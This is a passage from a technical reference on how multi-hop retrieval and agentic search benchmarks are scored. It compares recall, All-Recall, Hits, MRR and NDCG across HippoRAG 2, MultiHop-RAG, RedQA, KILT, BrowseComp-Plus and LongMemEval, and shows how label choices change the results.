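| HippoRAG 2 | 74.7% | 90.4% | 96.3% |

The original HippoRAG gained little from the stronger model because it used vectors only to match names, which discards the rest of the question. HippoRAG 2 compares the whole question with the triples, has a language model remove irrelevant triples, and adds the passages themselves to the graph as nodes. Its Recall@5 on MuSiQue was 74.7%. This fell to 53.8% when it matched names as the original did, to 63.7% without the passage nodes, and only to 73.0% without the filter.

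One of the paper's examples shows how the cutoff can change a comparison. For the question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?", both NV-Embed-v2 and HippoRAG 2 ranked the article on Hort first and an irrelevant one on Horton Park in Minnesota second. In third place, NV-Embed-v2 returned the English county of Hertfordshire, while HippoRAG 2 returned Montebello, New York, Hort's birthplace. The two systems tie on every metric at k = 2, but at k = 3 HippoRAG 2 has retrieved all the evidence and NV-Embed-v2 only half.

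The 2025 paper reports only Recall@5 for retrieval, so we don't know whether the All-Recall gaps are again larger. On HotpotQA, the formula for two gold passages and the 100% limit on Hits put All-Recall@5 between 92.6% and 96.3% for HippoRAG 2 and between 89.0% and 94.5% for NV-Embed-v2. These ranges overlap, so either system could have the higher All-Recall@5. The possible range is much wider on MuSiQue, which mixes questions that need two, three and four passages.

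With Llama-3.3-70B as the reader, HippoRAG 2 beat NV-Embed-v2 in answer F1 by 9.5 points on 2Wiki, 2.9 on MuSiQue and 0.2 on HotpotQA. Its lead in Recall@5 was also largest on 2Wiki (13.9 points), followed by MuSiQue (5.0) and HotpotQA (1.8).

### MultiHop-RAG and its uncertain Hits

*MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024) is a benchmark of 2,556 questions that GPT-4 generated from 609 news articles. Answering 2,255 of them requires two to four pieces of evidence, and the other 301 have no answer in the articles. A typical question is whether Engadget reported a discount on a MacBook Air before The Verge reported one on a pair of Samsung earbuds.

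The benchmark's retrieval scores include Hits@4, Hits@10 and MRR@10. MRR is a poor measure for these questions. A search that ranks the Engadget report first and misses the one in The Verge gets a reciprocal rank of 1, although a reader needs both reports to work out the order of events.

Papers define Hits differently. Tang and Yang define it as the fraction of the evidence that appears in the top K, which is the same as Recall@K. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cites them for the metric but defines it as the percentage of questions with at least one gold item in the top K. Hits results from different papers on this benchmark may therefore not be comparable.

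Even Tang and Yang's definition does not specify whether they average the fraction of evidence retrieved over questions or pool the evidence from all questions, as DyadMem's Recall@All does. Pooling would raise the weight of questions with four pieces of evidence from 18% to 26%.

Tang and Yang also do not state when a chunk matches a piece of evidence. The evidence consists of sentences, but the retrieved chunks are 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long. A chunk might have to contain the whole sentence, contain part of it, or only come from the right article.

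The rule matters more than usual because the chunks overlap. *Multi-Meta-RAG* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2024) reports that the original set-up used an overlap of 200 tokens. Each chunk adds only 56 new tokens to the one before it, so about four chunks can contain the same short sentence. A fraction of evidence found should count that sentence once, but mean average precision (MAP), a third score on the benchmark, could count it four times because it averages the precision at each rank where a relevant item appears.

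Poliakov and Shvai cut the overlap to 32 tokens and reran the baselines with the benchmark's own evaluation script. With the embedding model bge-large-en-v1.5 followed by a reordering model, Hits@10 rose from 0.718 to 0.749 and MRR@10 from 0.563 to 0.603, but MAP@10 fell from 0.476 to 0.269. The change in overlap is a plausible cause of the drop in MAP@10, but neither paper tests this.

Their own method has a language model read the names of the news sources in the question and then searches only those sources. With the embedding model voyage-02, it raised Hits@4 from 0.663 to 0.792. GPT-4's answer accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.606, still far below the 0.89 that Tang and Yang measured with oracle retrieval, which gives the model exactly the gold evidence. The comparison is slightly uneven because Tang and Yang left the 301 unanswerable questions out of the oracle test.

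### Documents that repeat themselves

HippoRAG's three benchmarks label particular passages as gold. This works tolerably on Wikipedia, where few facts appear in more than one of the sampled passages. Annual reports and patents often repeat the same facts, as clinical notes do, so a retriever can find a passage with the right fact and get no credit because only another copy is labelled. This is more likely when a question needs several facts, and a single missed credit reduces that question's All-Recall to 0.

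*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) proposes a method for building benchmarks that accept any passage containing the required fact. Cho and Lee used it to make RedQA, a set of 2,418 questions on four collections.

| Collection | Source | Chunks | Redundancy | Similarity | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Annual reports of six US technology companies | 3,281 | 63.2% | 35.1% | 645 |
| Patent | 50 US patent documents | 3,339 | 49.7% | 29.0% | 480 |
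| Legal | Six titles of the US Code | 4,090 | 25.1% | 40.7% | 605 |
| General-Wiki | Wikipedia passages from HotpotQA | 3,218 | 1.4% | 8.8% | 688 |

Redundancy is the share of selected facts that also appear in another chunk. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of two chunks, which can be high even when their facts differ. The Legal collection has the most similar chunks but much less redundancy than Finance.

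RARE builds a benchmark in five steps.

1. GPT-5 Nano splits each 512-token chunk into atomic facts, statements that can't be divided further. One from RedQA is "Amazon's long-term debt was $52,623 million as of December 31, 2024."
2. The same model discards incomplete or trivial facts, ranks the others, and keeps the best three from each chunk.
3. For each fact kept, a vector search collects every fact from other chunks with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. GPT-5 Nano then decides which of them state the same thing.
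4. GPT-5 receives 100 facts, chooses one to four that belong together, and writes ten versions of a question that needs all of them. The number of facts is the number of hops.
5. GPT-5 Nano checks each version against five rules, such as that the question must not give away the answer. Failing one rule is enough to discard a version, and the best survivor enters the benchmark.

The low threshold in step 3 is meant to catch all plausible matches, and the language model then rejects the wrong ones. Under its instructions, "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level" is equivalent to a sentence about H₂O at standard atmospheric pressure, but "The patent was filed in 2023" and "The patent was granted in 2023" are different facts despite their nearly identical wording.

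In steps 2 and 5, Cho and Lee ask the model to rank the candidates separately on criteria such as clarity and completeness, and then add up the reciprocals of the ranks. A candidate that came 1st, 2nd and 4th scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. In a test on 100 HotpotQA passages, this method ranked the sentences that people had marked as evidence higher (NDCG@3 of 0.463) than asking for one overall ranking did (0.352).

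### Scoring with equivalent passages

The gold set for a RedQA question includes the chunk each fact came from and every other chunk that states the same fact. The score depends on how a benchmark groups these chunks. One question asks who is responsible for internal control over financial reporting and which executives supervise it. Suppose the question came from chunks 1 and 4, chunks 1, 7 and 9 state that management is responsible, and only chunk 4 names the executives. A system retrieves chunks 7 and 4.

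| Gold set | Recall | All-Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Source chunks only: 1 and 4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One list of all four chunks | 2/4 | 0 |
| One group per fact: any of 1, 7, 9, and 4 | 1 | 1 |

The system has everything it needs, but it gets full credit only with the grouped gold set. Adding the copies to one list doesn't help, because the system must then retrieve every copy. With more copies, Recall would fall below the score on the source chunks.

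Cho and Lee use two main scores. Coverage@10 is the fraction of the required facts that appear in the top 10, and PerfRecall@10 is the share of questions for which all of them appear there. These scores correspond to Recall and All-Recall, but they count required facts. PerfRecall is close to CloneMem's "All-Any", which requires at least one supporting item for every fact.

RedQA also reports MRR, but its figures don't fit the usual definition, which counts only the first gold item. On two-hop General-Wiki questions, Qwen3-8B, an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, has an MRR of 0.714 and an NDCG@10 of 0.950. Under the usual definition, an MRR of 0.714 with two gold items would limit NDCG@10 to about 0.82. The figures would fit if RedQA averaged the reciprocal ranks of both items. A perfect ranking would then score (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75, and less with each added hop. An MRR from RedQA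 is therefore not comparable with one from MS MARCO.

### What RedQA found

Cho and Lee tested BM25 and eight embedding models. The results for Qwen3-8B show how far the two main scores can differ.

| Collection | Coverage@10 | PerfRecall@10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-Wiki | 93.6% | 88.7% | 4.9 |
| Patent | 84.1% | 63.1% | 20.9 |
| Finance | 72.9% | 47.4% | 25.5 |
| Legal | 67.2% | 41.5% | 25.7 |

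On the Legal questions, the average search finds two-thirds of the required information, but fewer than half of the searches find all of it. Coverage and PerfRecall can also rank models differently. In Finance, Qwen3-8B has slightly higher Coverage than the 4-billion-parameter version (72.9% to 72.4%) but slightly lower PerfRecall (47.4% to 48.8%).

Across the four collections, PerfRecall falls as the similarity between chunks rises, but it does not fall consistently as redundancy rises. Finance is the most redundant collection, yet it scores higher than Legal. Cho and Lee suggest that similar chunks make the right one harder to find, while repeated facts can help because more than one chunk is acceptable. Four collections are too few to establish this, and they also differ in subject and style.

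The number of hops has a larger effect. These are Qwen3-8B's PerfRecall@10 scores.

| Collection | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-Wiki | 100.0% | 96.0% | 84.9% | 66.4% |
| Patent | 94.5% | 71.1% | 54.1% | 27.9% |
| Finance | 90.1% | 59.4% | 32.4% | 8.5% |
| Legal | 85.7% | 46.5% | 25.0% | 5.0% |

Part of the fall in Finance, from 90.1% to 8.5%, comes from needing four facts instead of one. If the search found each fact 90.1% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all four 66% of the time. The rest comes from the facts becoming harder to find. Coverage@10 drops from 90.1% at one hop to 57.8% at four, and a search that found each fact independently at that rate would find all four 11% of the time.

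Cho and Lee attribute the drop to near-duplicates, which fill the ten places with repeats of the same fact. The questions may also contribute. One four-hop question asks what practice Meta uses to match accounts, which change to a mobile operating system limited its advertising, which laws restrict its use of data, and what the EU decided on July 10, 2023. A single vector has to represent all four parts, and they don't form a chain like the one about Alhandra, where one fact leads to the next. A system that split the question into parts might do much better, even with the same duplicates.

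The 8.5% is also based on few cases. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 13 of the 153 four-hop questions in Finance, and the best model at that depth, E5-Mistral, succeeded on 22 (14.4%). Performance clearly drops sharply for every model, but these counts are too small to rank the models clearly at four hops.

### Retrieval and answers on RedQA

Cho and Lee tested whether better retrieval led to better answers by giving the retrieved text to GPT-5 Mini and having GPT-5 judge its answers. They also asked GPT-5 Mini the same questions without retrieved text. The figures are averages over all nine retrievers.

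| Collection | Accuracy without retrieval | PerfRecall@10 | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-Wiki | 73.7% | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| Patent | 25.0% | 60.6% | 58.4% |
| Finance | 42.3% | 42.5% | 55.9% |
| Legal | 26.1% | 34.8% | 45.8% |

PerfRecall ranks the collections in the same order as accuracy does, but it poorly predicts the size of the accuracy gaps between them. Patent is 18 points ahead of Finance on PerfRecall but less than 3 points ahead on accuracy. On General-Wiki, the two percentages are almost equal, even though the reader answered some questions incorrectly with complete evidence and others correctly without it.

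Cho and Lee separated these cases by sorting the questions according to whether the search had found everything and whether GPT-5 Mini had been right without retrieval. When the search succeeded on questions the model had got wrong without retrieval, the model answered 82% to 83% of them correctly in Finance and Legal, but only 71.3% in Patent. Accuracy in Patent falls short of PerfRecall because the model often has the technical evidence and still gets the answer wrong.

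When the search returned incomplete evidence, the model often failed on questions it had answered correctly without retrieval. It answered only about half of these questions correctly in Finance, Legal and Patent, and 9.6% on General-Wiki. Cho and Lee call this over-abstention, because the model relied on the incomplete text and declined to answer from its own knowledge. A failed search can therefore be worse than no search, and no retrieval metric measures this harm.

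A low PerfRecall doesn't rule out a correct answer either. In Finance, GPT-5 Mini correctly answered 24.9% of the questions that it had gotten wrong without retrieval and for which the search missed some of the evidence. Partial evidence plus what the model already knew was sometimes enough. Coverage describes the search better than PerfRecall in these cases because it gives partial credit.

Some questions may also need less evidence than their labels indicate. A two-hop Patent question asks what the layer on a lithium-ion battery's anode current collector is commonly made of. Its two facts are that the collector carries a layer of negative-electrode material and that this material is usually graphitic carbon. A reader could probably answer from the second fact alone, but PerfRecall would count a search that found only that fact as a failure.

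### How far to trust the gold sets

Language models wrote RedQA's questions, filtered them and decided which facts were equivalent, so the models' mistakes can affect both the questions and the labels. Eight researchers checked 480 of the filters' decisions, half on facts and half on questions. They overruled many rejections, including 59 of 120 rejected questions. Cho and Lee accept this because they would rather lose good questions than keep bad ones. They report that flawed items that passed the filters made up 4.2% of all 480 items. Among the 120 questions that had passed, the researchers found 12 flawed, or 10%, which is a more useful figure for anyone using the benchmark.

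That check covered the filters but not the equivalence judgements, on which the gold sets depend. If GPT-5 Nano misses an equivalent fact, retrievers get no credit for finding it, and if it wrongly accepts a fact as equivalent, they get credit they shouldn't. The fixed similarity threshold of 0.5 makes misses more likely, because pairs below it never reach the model. Cho and Lee acknowledge that the best threshold may differ between fields.

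The RedQA paper also acknowledges that questions with more hops tend to read like lists. Every score in its main experiments uses the grouped gold sets, so the results don't show how much lower the same systems would have scored with one labelled chunk per fact. Scoring both ways would take little extra work, since the search results are the same and only the labels change. Building the benchmark cost about $660 in model fees, including $97 for tracking equivalent facts.

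## Gold documents and evidence documents: BrowseComp-Plus

RedQA labels chunks of 512 tokens, but many benchmarks label whole documents. Document labels stay valid no matter how a system splits the text. They are also less strict, because a retrieved document gets full credit even if the reader receives only an unhelpful part of it.

### KILT and R-precision

Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, moved eleven datasets for question answering, fact checking and similar tasks onto one copy of Wikipedia, with 5.9 million articles from August 2019. They scored retrieval by page, mainly with R-precision. If a question has R gold pages, and r of them are among the first R results, then

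R-precision = r / R.

The cutoff depends on the question. With one gold page, the score is 1 if that page comes first and 0 otherwise. HotpotQA questions have two gold pages, so a system that ranks them first and third scores 1/2.

Some inputs have several alternative gold sets, each sufficient on its own. KILT then uses the set with the highest R-precision. It also defines Recall@k unusually, as the fraction of these sets that the top k results contain in full. Suppose pages A and B together, or page C alone, would settle a claim, and a system returns A, C and D in that order.

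- R-precision is 1/2, because A is one of the two pages in the first set.
- KILT's Recall@3 is 1/2, because only the set with page C is complete.
- The usual Recall@3, over all three gold pages, is 2/3.

C alone is enough for the reader to answer. But a correct answer would get no credit under the benchmark's combined "KILT scores", which count an answer only if R-precision is 1. Petroni and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted systems to support their answers with evidence. For one system, RAG, the rule lowered the share of answers counted as correct from 44.4% to 32.7% on Natural Questions and from 27.0% to 3.2% on HotpotQA.

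### A fixed pool for hard browsing questions

BrowseComp is a 2025 benchmark of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. Agents normally answer them with commercial search engines, so a score depends on both the agent and a search engine that may change at any time. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed pool of 100,195 documents, so researchers can change the agent or the retriever and keep everything else the same.

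One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three co-authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. The answer is "The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread".

Chen and colleagues built the benchmark in four steps.

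1. OpenAI's o3 model received each question with its answer and searched the web for pages that supported each clue. Chen and colleagues dropped questions for which o3 returned nothing usable or cited a page they could not download, which left 1,005.
2. Fourteen university students spent over 400 hours checking the documents. They marked the text that supported each clue and decided whether the documents together answered the whole question. If not, they searched for better ones for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.
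3. The students also marked the documents that contained the final answer.
4. To add distractors, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and Chen and colleagues collected up to 100 Google results for each.

The documents therefore have two sets of labels. Evidence documents support a clue or the answer, and there are 6.1 per question on average. In this benchmark, gold documents are the evidence documents that contain the final answer, and there are 2.9 per question on average. In the example, the bread paper is a gold document, while the web pages that establish the co-authors' job and degree are only evidence documents.

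A gold document doesn't need to contain the answer string. If the answer is that an author has "7" publications, a web page that lists all seven publications qualifies as a gold document. Gold labels therefore cover many of the relevant documents that string matching misses.

A gold document can contain the answer without proving it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe gold documents as sufficient to derive the answer, but the bread paper may not confirm where its authors worked. An agent also doesn't need every gold document. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) found that the answer to a typical question appears in two documents, and for some questions in up to ten, and that any one copy is enough. Recall over the gold set therefore penalises agents for missing duplicates, as with RedQA's ungrouped gold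 sets.

### How the label set changes the scores

Chen and colleagues first tested retrievers without an agent, using the full text of each question as the query.

| Retriever | Recall@5, evidence | Recall@5, gold | Recall@100, evidence | Recall@100, gold | NDCG@10, evidence | NDCG@10, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-Embed-0.6B | 6.2 | 8.5 | 26.5 | 30.5 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
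| Qwen3-Embed-4B | 9.8 | 13.0 | 40.2 | 47.3 | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 12.2 | 15.3 | 43.6 | 49.7 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 14.5 | 18.5 | 47.7 | 55.8 | 20.3 | 19.5 |

Switching from evidence to gold labels raises every Recall score, but lowers NDCG@10 for every retriever except BM25. To see how this can happen with the bread question, suppose a search returns the co-author's page first and the bread paper third, with irrelevant documents in the other places.

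| Label set | Labelled documents | Recall@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 3 | 2/3 | (1 + 0.5) / 2.13 = 0.70 |
| Gold | 1 | 1 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.50 |

Under the gold labels, Recall is perfect because the search found every relevant document. But the co-author's page now counts as irrelevant and ranks above the right result, which lowers NDCG.

The retrievers rank in the same order under both label sets. The choice of labels matters more when someone compares a gold score from one paper with an evidence score from another. For Qwen3-Embed-8B, the difference in labels alone would change Recall@100 by eight points.

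### Recall over a whole search

An agent writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again, so there is no single ranked list to score. Texttron's *BrowseComp-Plus*, the project's web page, gives recall as the fraction of evidence documents that at least one search call returned. If E is the set of evidence documents and D₁ to Dₘ are the results of the agent's m calls,

Recall = |E ∩ (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₘ)| / |E|.

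This score cannot fall as an agent keeps searching. Suppose a question has four evidence documents, A to D, and each search call returns five documents.

| Call | Evidence documents returned | Found so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1/4 |
| 2 | A, B | A, B | 2/4 |
| 3 | none | A, B | 2/4 |
| 4 | B, C | A, B, C | 3/4 |

An agent that stops after two calls scores 0.5, and one that makes all four scores 0.75, even though both use the same retriever. The later calls are no better than the earlier ones, since the first two return an average of 37.5% of the evidence each and the last two return 25%.

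Chen and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort, and it searched more often when the effort was higher.

| Effort | BM25 recall | BM25 calls | Qwen3-Embed-8B recall | Qwen3-Embed-8B calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.4% | 1.9 | 17.4% | 1.9 |
| Medium | 22.0% | 13.7 | 41.3% | 13.6 |
| High | 32.0% | 26.9 | 49.3% | 23.9 |

Qwen3-Embed-8B has much higher recall than BM25 when the two retrievers get similar numbers of calls. BM25 at high effort, with about 14 times as many calls, has higher recall (32.0%) than Qwen3-Embed-8B at low effort (17.4%).

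An agent that searches more than another doesn't necessarily have higher recall. Liu and colleagues gave six agents the same retriever. GLM 5.1 made a median of 14 searches per question and found 78.7% of the gold documents, while gpt-oss-120b made a median of 33 and found 52.0%. Part of the reason is that agents keep searching when they can't find the answer, and failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones.

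The number of calls also doesn't show how many documents each call returned. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) tested an agent whose search tool stores up to 1,000 results per call but initially shows the model only five. With GPT-5.5, the agent averaged 13.5 searches, which could return up to 13% of the pool. Its 94.7% recall is therefore much less impressive than the same recall with five documents per call.

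Two other approaches control for effort directly. Liu and colleagues measure recall after a fixed number of searches, such as 25, and use the final recall for runs that end sooner. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) sets a fixed limit on the number of pages returned for each question, which an agent can retrieve in a few long lists or many short ones.

Some results are hard to interpret even with the number of calls. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* has two entries that pair GPT-5 with Mixedbread Search. In Tevatron's data, one has 74.1% accuracy and 80.3% recall with 21 calls, and the other has 78.4% accuracy but only 48.9% recall with 45 calls. The data include no explanation, but developers may differ in which documents they record as retrieved, for example when an agent passes some of its searches to other agents.

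### A weak and a strong retriever

The main experiment gave each agent BM25 and then Qwen3-Embed-8B, with five results per call. These are four of the agents.

| Agent | Retriever | Accuracy | Recall | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 23.2 |
| | Qwen3-Embed-8B | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | BM25 | 28.7% | 35.5% | 19.5 |
| | Qwen3-Embed-8B | 42.9% | 52.6% | 18.4 |
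| Opus 4 | BM25 | 15.5% | 23.0% | 11.2 |
| | Qwen3-Embed-8B | 36.1% | 50.8% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 14.6% | 16.4% | 10.4 |
| | Qwen3-Embed-8B | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |

With the stronger retriever, every agent found more evidence and answered more questions correctly while making fewer calls, so extra searching can't explain the gains. In a revised version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a model that reorders the top 20 results. It raised GPT-4.1's recall from 36.9% to 51.5% and its accuracy from 35.4% to 47.1%, with almost the same number of calls.

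Recall doesn't fully determine accuracy, though. With Qwen3-Embed-8B, Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120b have similar recall, but gpt-oss-120b is almost seven points more accurate. Opus 4 is better at citing its sources. It cited 72% of the evidence documents it retrieved, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-120b.

BM25 was also weaker than it needed to be, as in the original DPR tests. Its default settings suit short passages, but these documents average over 5,000 words. On 100 of the questions, Hsu and colleagues found that better settings raised their GPT-5.4 agent's accuracy from 64% to 82%. The agent made about 23 tool calls either way. They chose the settings using a sample from the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

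### Did the right passage reach the reader?

An evidence document counts as found as soon as a search returns it, but in the main experiment the agents saw only its first 512 tokens. Hsu and colleagues report a median document length of about 2,000 tokens, so an agent typically saw about a quarter of a document. The mean is 7,846 tokens, according to *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), because some documents are far longer.

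Web pages often state their main facts early, so truncated documents often still contain the answer. For 86.5% of questions, the answer appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document. For the other questions, an agent that sees only those tokens could have perfect recall and never see the answer. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%, but Qwen3-32B rarely used the option and gained only 1.3 points. Meng and colleagues instead split the pool into 2.8 million passages, which gave their agents more room for searching than truncated documents did.

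Using passages instead of documents doesn't solve the scoring problem because, according to *From Crawled to Published*, the benchmark supplies only document-level labels. The students marked supporting text while checking the documents, but that study had to locate the evidence again with matching rules and a language model.

Hsu and colleagues distinguish documents that the search returned, documents whose excerpts the model saw, and documents that the model opened or cited. The table shows evidence recall at each of these three stages. For the first system, from the original benchmark, recall is the same at the first two stages because the model saw an excerpt of every result.

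| System | Returned | Seen | Opened or cited | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Qwen3-Embed-8B | 79.0% | 79.0% | not reported | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 with Pi-Serini (BM25) | 90.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with Pi-Serini (BM25) | 94.7% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 83.1% |

Hsu and colleagues used a different model to judge answers, so their accuracy for the first system differs slightly from the figure above. They conclude that their agent far outperforms the earlier systems on recall, which is true of the documents returned. But when both agents used the same GPT-5 model, theirs saw less of the evidence than the earlier one did. It was still slightly more accurate, perhaps because it could open full documents.

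Searching deeper has the same effect. When Hsu and colleagues increased the number of results per call from 5 to 1,000, recall of returned documents rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but recall of seen documents never rose above 74.7%.

Even text that reaches the model may not help. Liu and colleagues checked whether agents had retrieved any gold document before answering wrongly. Five of the six agents had done so for 36% to 48% of their wrong answers, and Kimi K2.6 had for 52%. Some of these errors were minor differences in the form of the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tracked four agents and found that the supporting evidence they retrieved appeared in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

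Oracle retrieval shows roughly how well a reader can answer when it has the right documents. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence documents. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 87.5% correctly with the evidence documents and 87.4% with only the gold ones. The other evidence documents seem to matter mainly for finding the answer, not for recognising it. Oracle retrieval also makes the task much easier, since a model that receives only the bread paper hardly needs to check who wrote it.

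### What the models already know

An agent that already knows the answer can search for it by name and quickly find the gold document, so its recall reflects its memory as well as its search. In the revised paper, GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions without any search and o3 answered 19.5%, while no other model exceeded 7.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that these two models may have been trained on BrowseComp.

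Liu and colleagues argue that memory explains little of the link between recall and accuracy. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. The agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. If agents could often answer from memory, those without a gold document should have been correct more often.

The results in *LiveBrowseComp* weaken that argument. It tested six models without tools and then with a search tool whose pool contained no evidence or gold documents. On average, the models solved 26.1% of the questions without tools but only 6.2% with the search tool. Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. A model can know an answer and abandon it when the search doesn't confirm it, similar to the over-abstention on RedQA, so a low score after a failed search doesn't show that the model knew nothing. Liu and colleagues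 acknowledge that their data can't separate skill at writing queries from the use of prior knowledge in writing them.

### Larger pools

A pool of 100,195 documents is much smaller than the web, so Chen and colleagues tested whether size matters by adding 9.7 million educational web pages. Recall@100 on the evidence documents fell from 47.7% to 37.6% for Qwen3-Embed-8B. Some of that drop may be due to missing labels, because nobody had labelled the new pages. But the accuracy of an agent using Qwen3-32B with this retriever also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, so the search probably got harder. BM25's Recall@100 rose from 4.7% to 8.0%, likely because a larger pool gives it better estimates of which words are rare. The ranking of the retrievers did not change.

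Newer benchmarks use larger collections. BrowseComp-Wikipedia, from *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, has agents search tens of millions of Wikipedia documents. *CMASS* (2026) moves BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia assembled for training language models. This tests whether an agent can find evidence in a collection that was not built around the questions. *CORE* (2026), a system for long searches, reports results on the original pool and both larger ones. BrowseComp-Wikipedia has 388 labelled documents for 232 questions, or 1.7 per question, compared with 6.1 in BrowseComp-Plus, so an agent's recall on one is not directly comparable to its recall on the other.

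## Gold sessions and gold rounds in chat histories: LongMemEval

In a chat history, the unit most like a document is a session, one conversation between a user and an assistant. A benchmark can mark either the whole session or only the message containing the answer as correct for a question, and a memory system can store and return either. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, released in 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025) labels both. Many developers of memory systems now test on it, and they use "recall" for several different scores.

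### Questions and histories

The benchmark has 500 questions that a user might ask about earlier chats, such as "Which airline did I fly with the most in March and April?" Language models drafted about 1,000 candidate questions of each type. Annotators kept about 5% and rewrote most of those. They then broke each answer into evidence statements, the separate facts that support it.

Each evidence statement got its own session, in which one language model played the user and another played the assistant for up to ten rounds. A round is one user message and the reply to it. The simulated user had to reveal the evidence indirectly, for example by asking for help with car insurance instead of announcing a new car. Annotators checked every session, edited about 70% of them, and marked where the evidence appeared.

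Wu and colleagues made each history by shuffling a question's evidence sessions among unrelated ones. Half of the unrelated sessions are simulated chats on other topics, and the rest come from two public collections of conversations with AI models. The histories come in two standard sizes.

- The S version has about 115,000 tokens per question, in roughly 48 sessions.
- The M version has about 1.5 million tokens per question, in 500 sessions.

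Every question has its own history, so the candidate pool is small. Five sessions picked at random would include a question's only gold session about 10% of the time in S and 1% of the time in M.

For 156 questions, all the evidence is in one session. Most of the others need evidence from several sessions, up to six. They require the assistant to combine facts, work out when things happened, or notice that newer information has replaced older.

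Thirty of the 500 questions have a false premise, and the right response is that the user never mentioned the matter. There is nothing to find, so h / g has no meaning. The scripts in the *LongMemEval* repository exclude these questions from retrieval scoring and score the other 470.

Wu and colleagues also cleaned the histories in September 2025, because some unrelated sessions could interfere with the correct answers. Scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

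### Session labels and turn labels

For each question, the data file lists the evidence sessions and flags the turns (single messages) that contain the evidence, so a system can search for either sessions or turns. The paper's experiments search for sessions or rounds, where a round is a user message and the assistant's reply. They match the question against only the user's message in each round, so the paper's rounds are nearly the same as the repository's turns.

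A session label gives credit for finding any part of the right conversation, which can raise scores substantially. In a test from *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026), each store held every user message from one evidence session, plus unrelated messages from the M version. With eight messages in the store, vector similarity search had a hit rate of 47% when only the message with the evidence counted, and 81% when any message from its session counted. With 2,048 messages, the rates were 7% and 12%.

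Software can also convert a ranking of turns into a ranking of sessions. The open-source memory program steel-memory, which has its own LongMemEval scorer, does this by replacing each turn with its session, removing repeats, and then taking the top k. Suppose the evidence is in sessions B and E, and the seven highest-ranked turns come from sessions A, A, B, A, C, D and E. The top five turns include evidence from B but not from E. The top five sessions are A, B, C, D and E, so the session score is perfect, even though a reader that receives only the top five turns would miss half of the evidence.

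### Any or all

steel-memory computes three scores for each question, and two of them have "recall" in their names:

- recall_any@k is Hits@k.
- recall_all@k is All-Recall@k.
- ndcg_any@k is a version of NDCG@k.

The first two names come from the benchmark's own scoring function, and neither score is the fraction h / g that this reference calls Recall@k. Grove (2026), a report by the makers of a memory system, ran that function unmodified and reported recall_any@5 as its headline result.

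Steel-memory's NDCG is also unusual because its discount starts at rank 3, so a gold item at rank 2 gets full credit. If a question's single gold session is ranked second, the score is 1.0 instead of the usual 0.63.

The remem project's *retrieval metrics* use the same "any" and "all" naming, while pgmnemo, a memory extension for PostgreSQL, uses plain "recall@k" for Hits@k.

Wu and colleagues report "Recall@k" without defining it or mentioning the two variants. Two details in the paper suggest that it means recall_all.

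First, NDCG@k can never exceed Hits@k, because on any question it is at most 1, and it is 0 if the top k contains no gold item. In the paper's results for temporal questions, NDCG@5 is higher than Recall@5 in eleven of twelve pairs. With rounds as the unit and no special treatment of dates, for example, Recall@5 is 0.421 and NDCG@5 is 0.462. Unless the figures contain errors, the reported Recall@5 therefore can't be recall_any, but it could be the fraction h / g.

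The second is in the appendix, where Wu and colleagues sort answers by whether retrieval succeeded. About 10% of correct answers followed a failed retrieval, mostly on questions about updated information. The search had found the new fact but not the one it replaced, which is a failure under their "strict" criterion but would be a success under recall_any.

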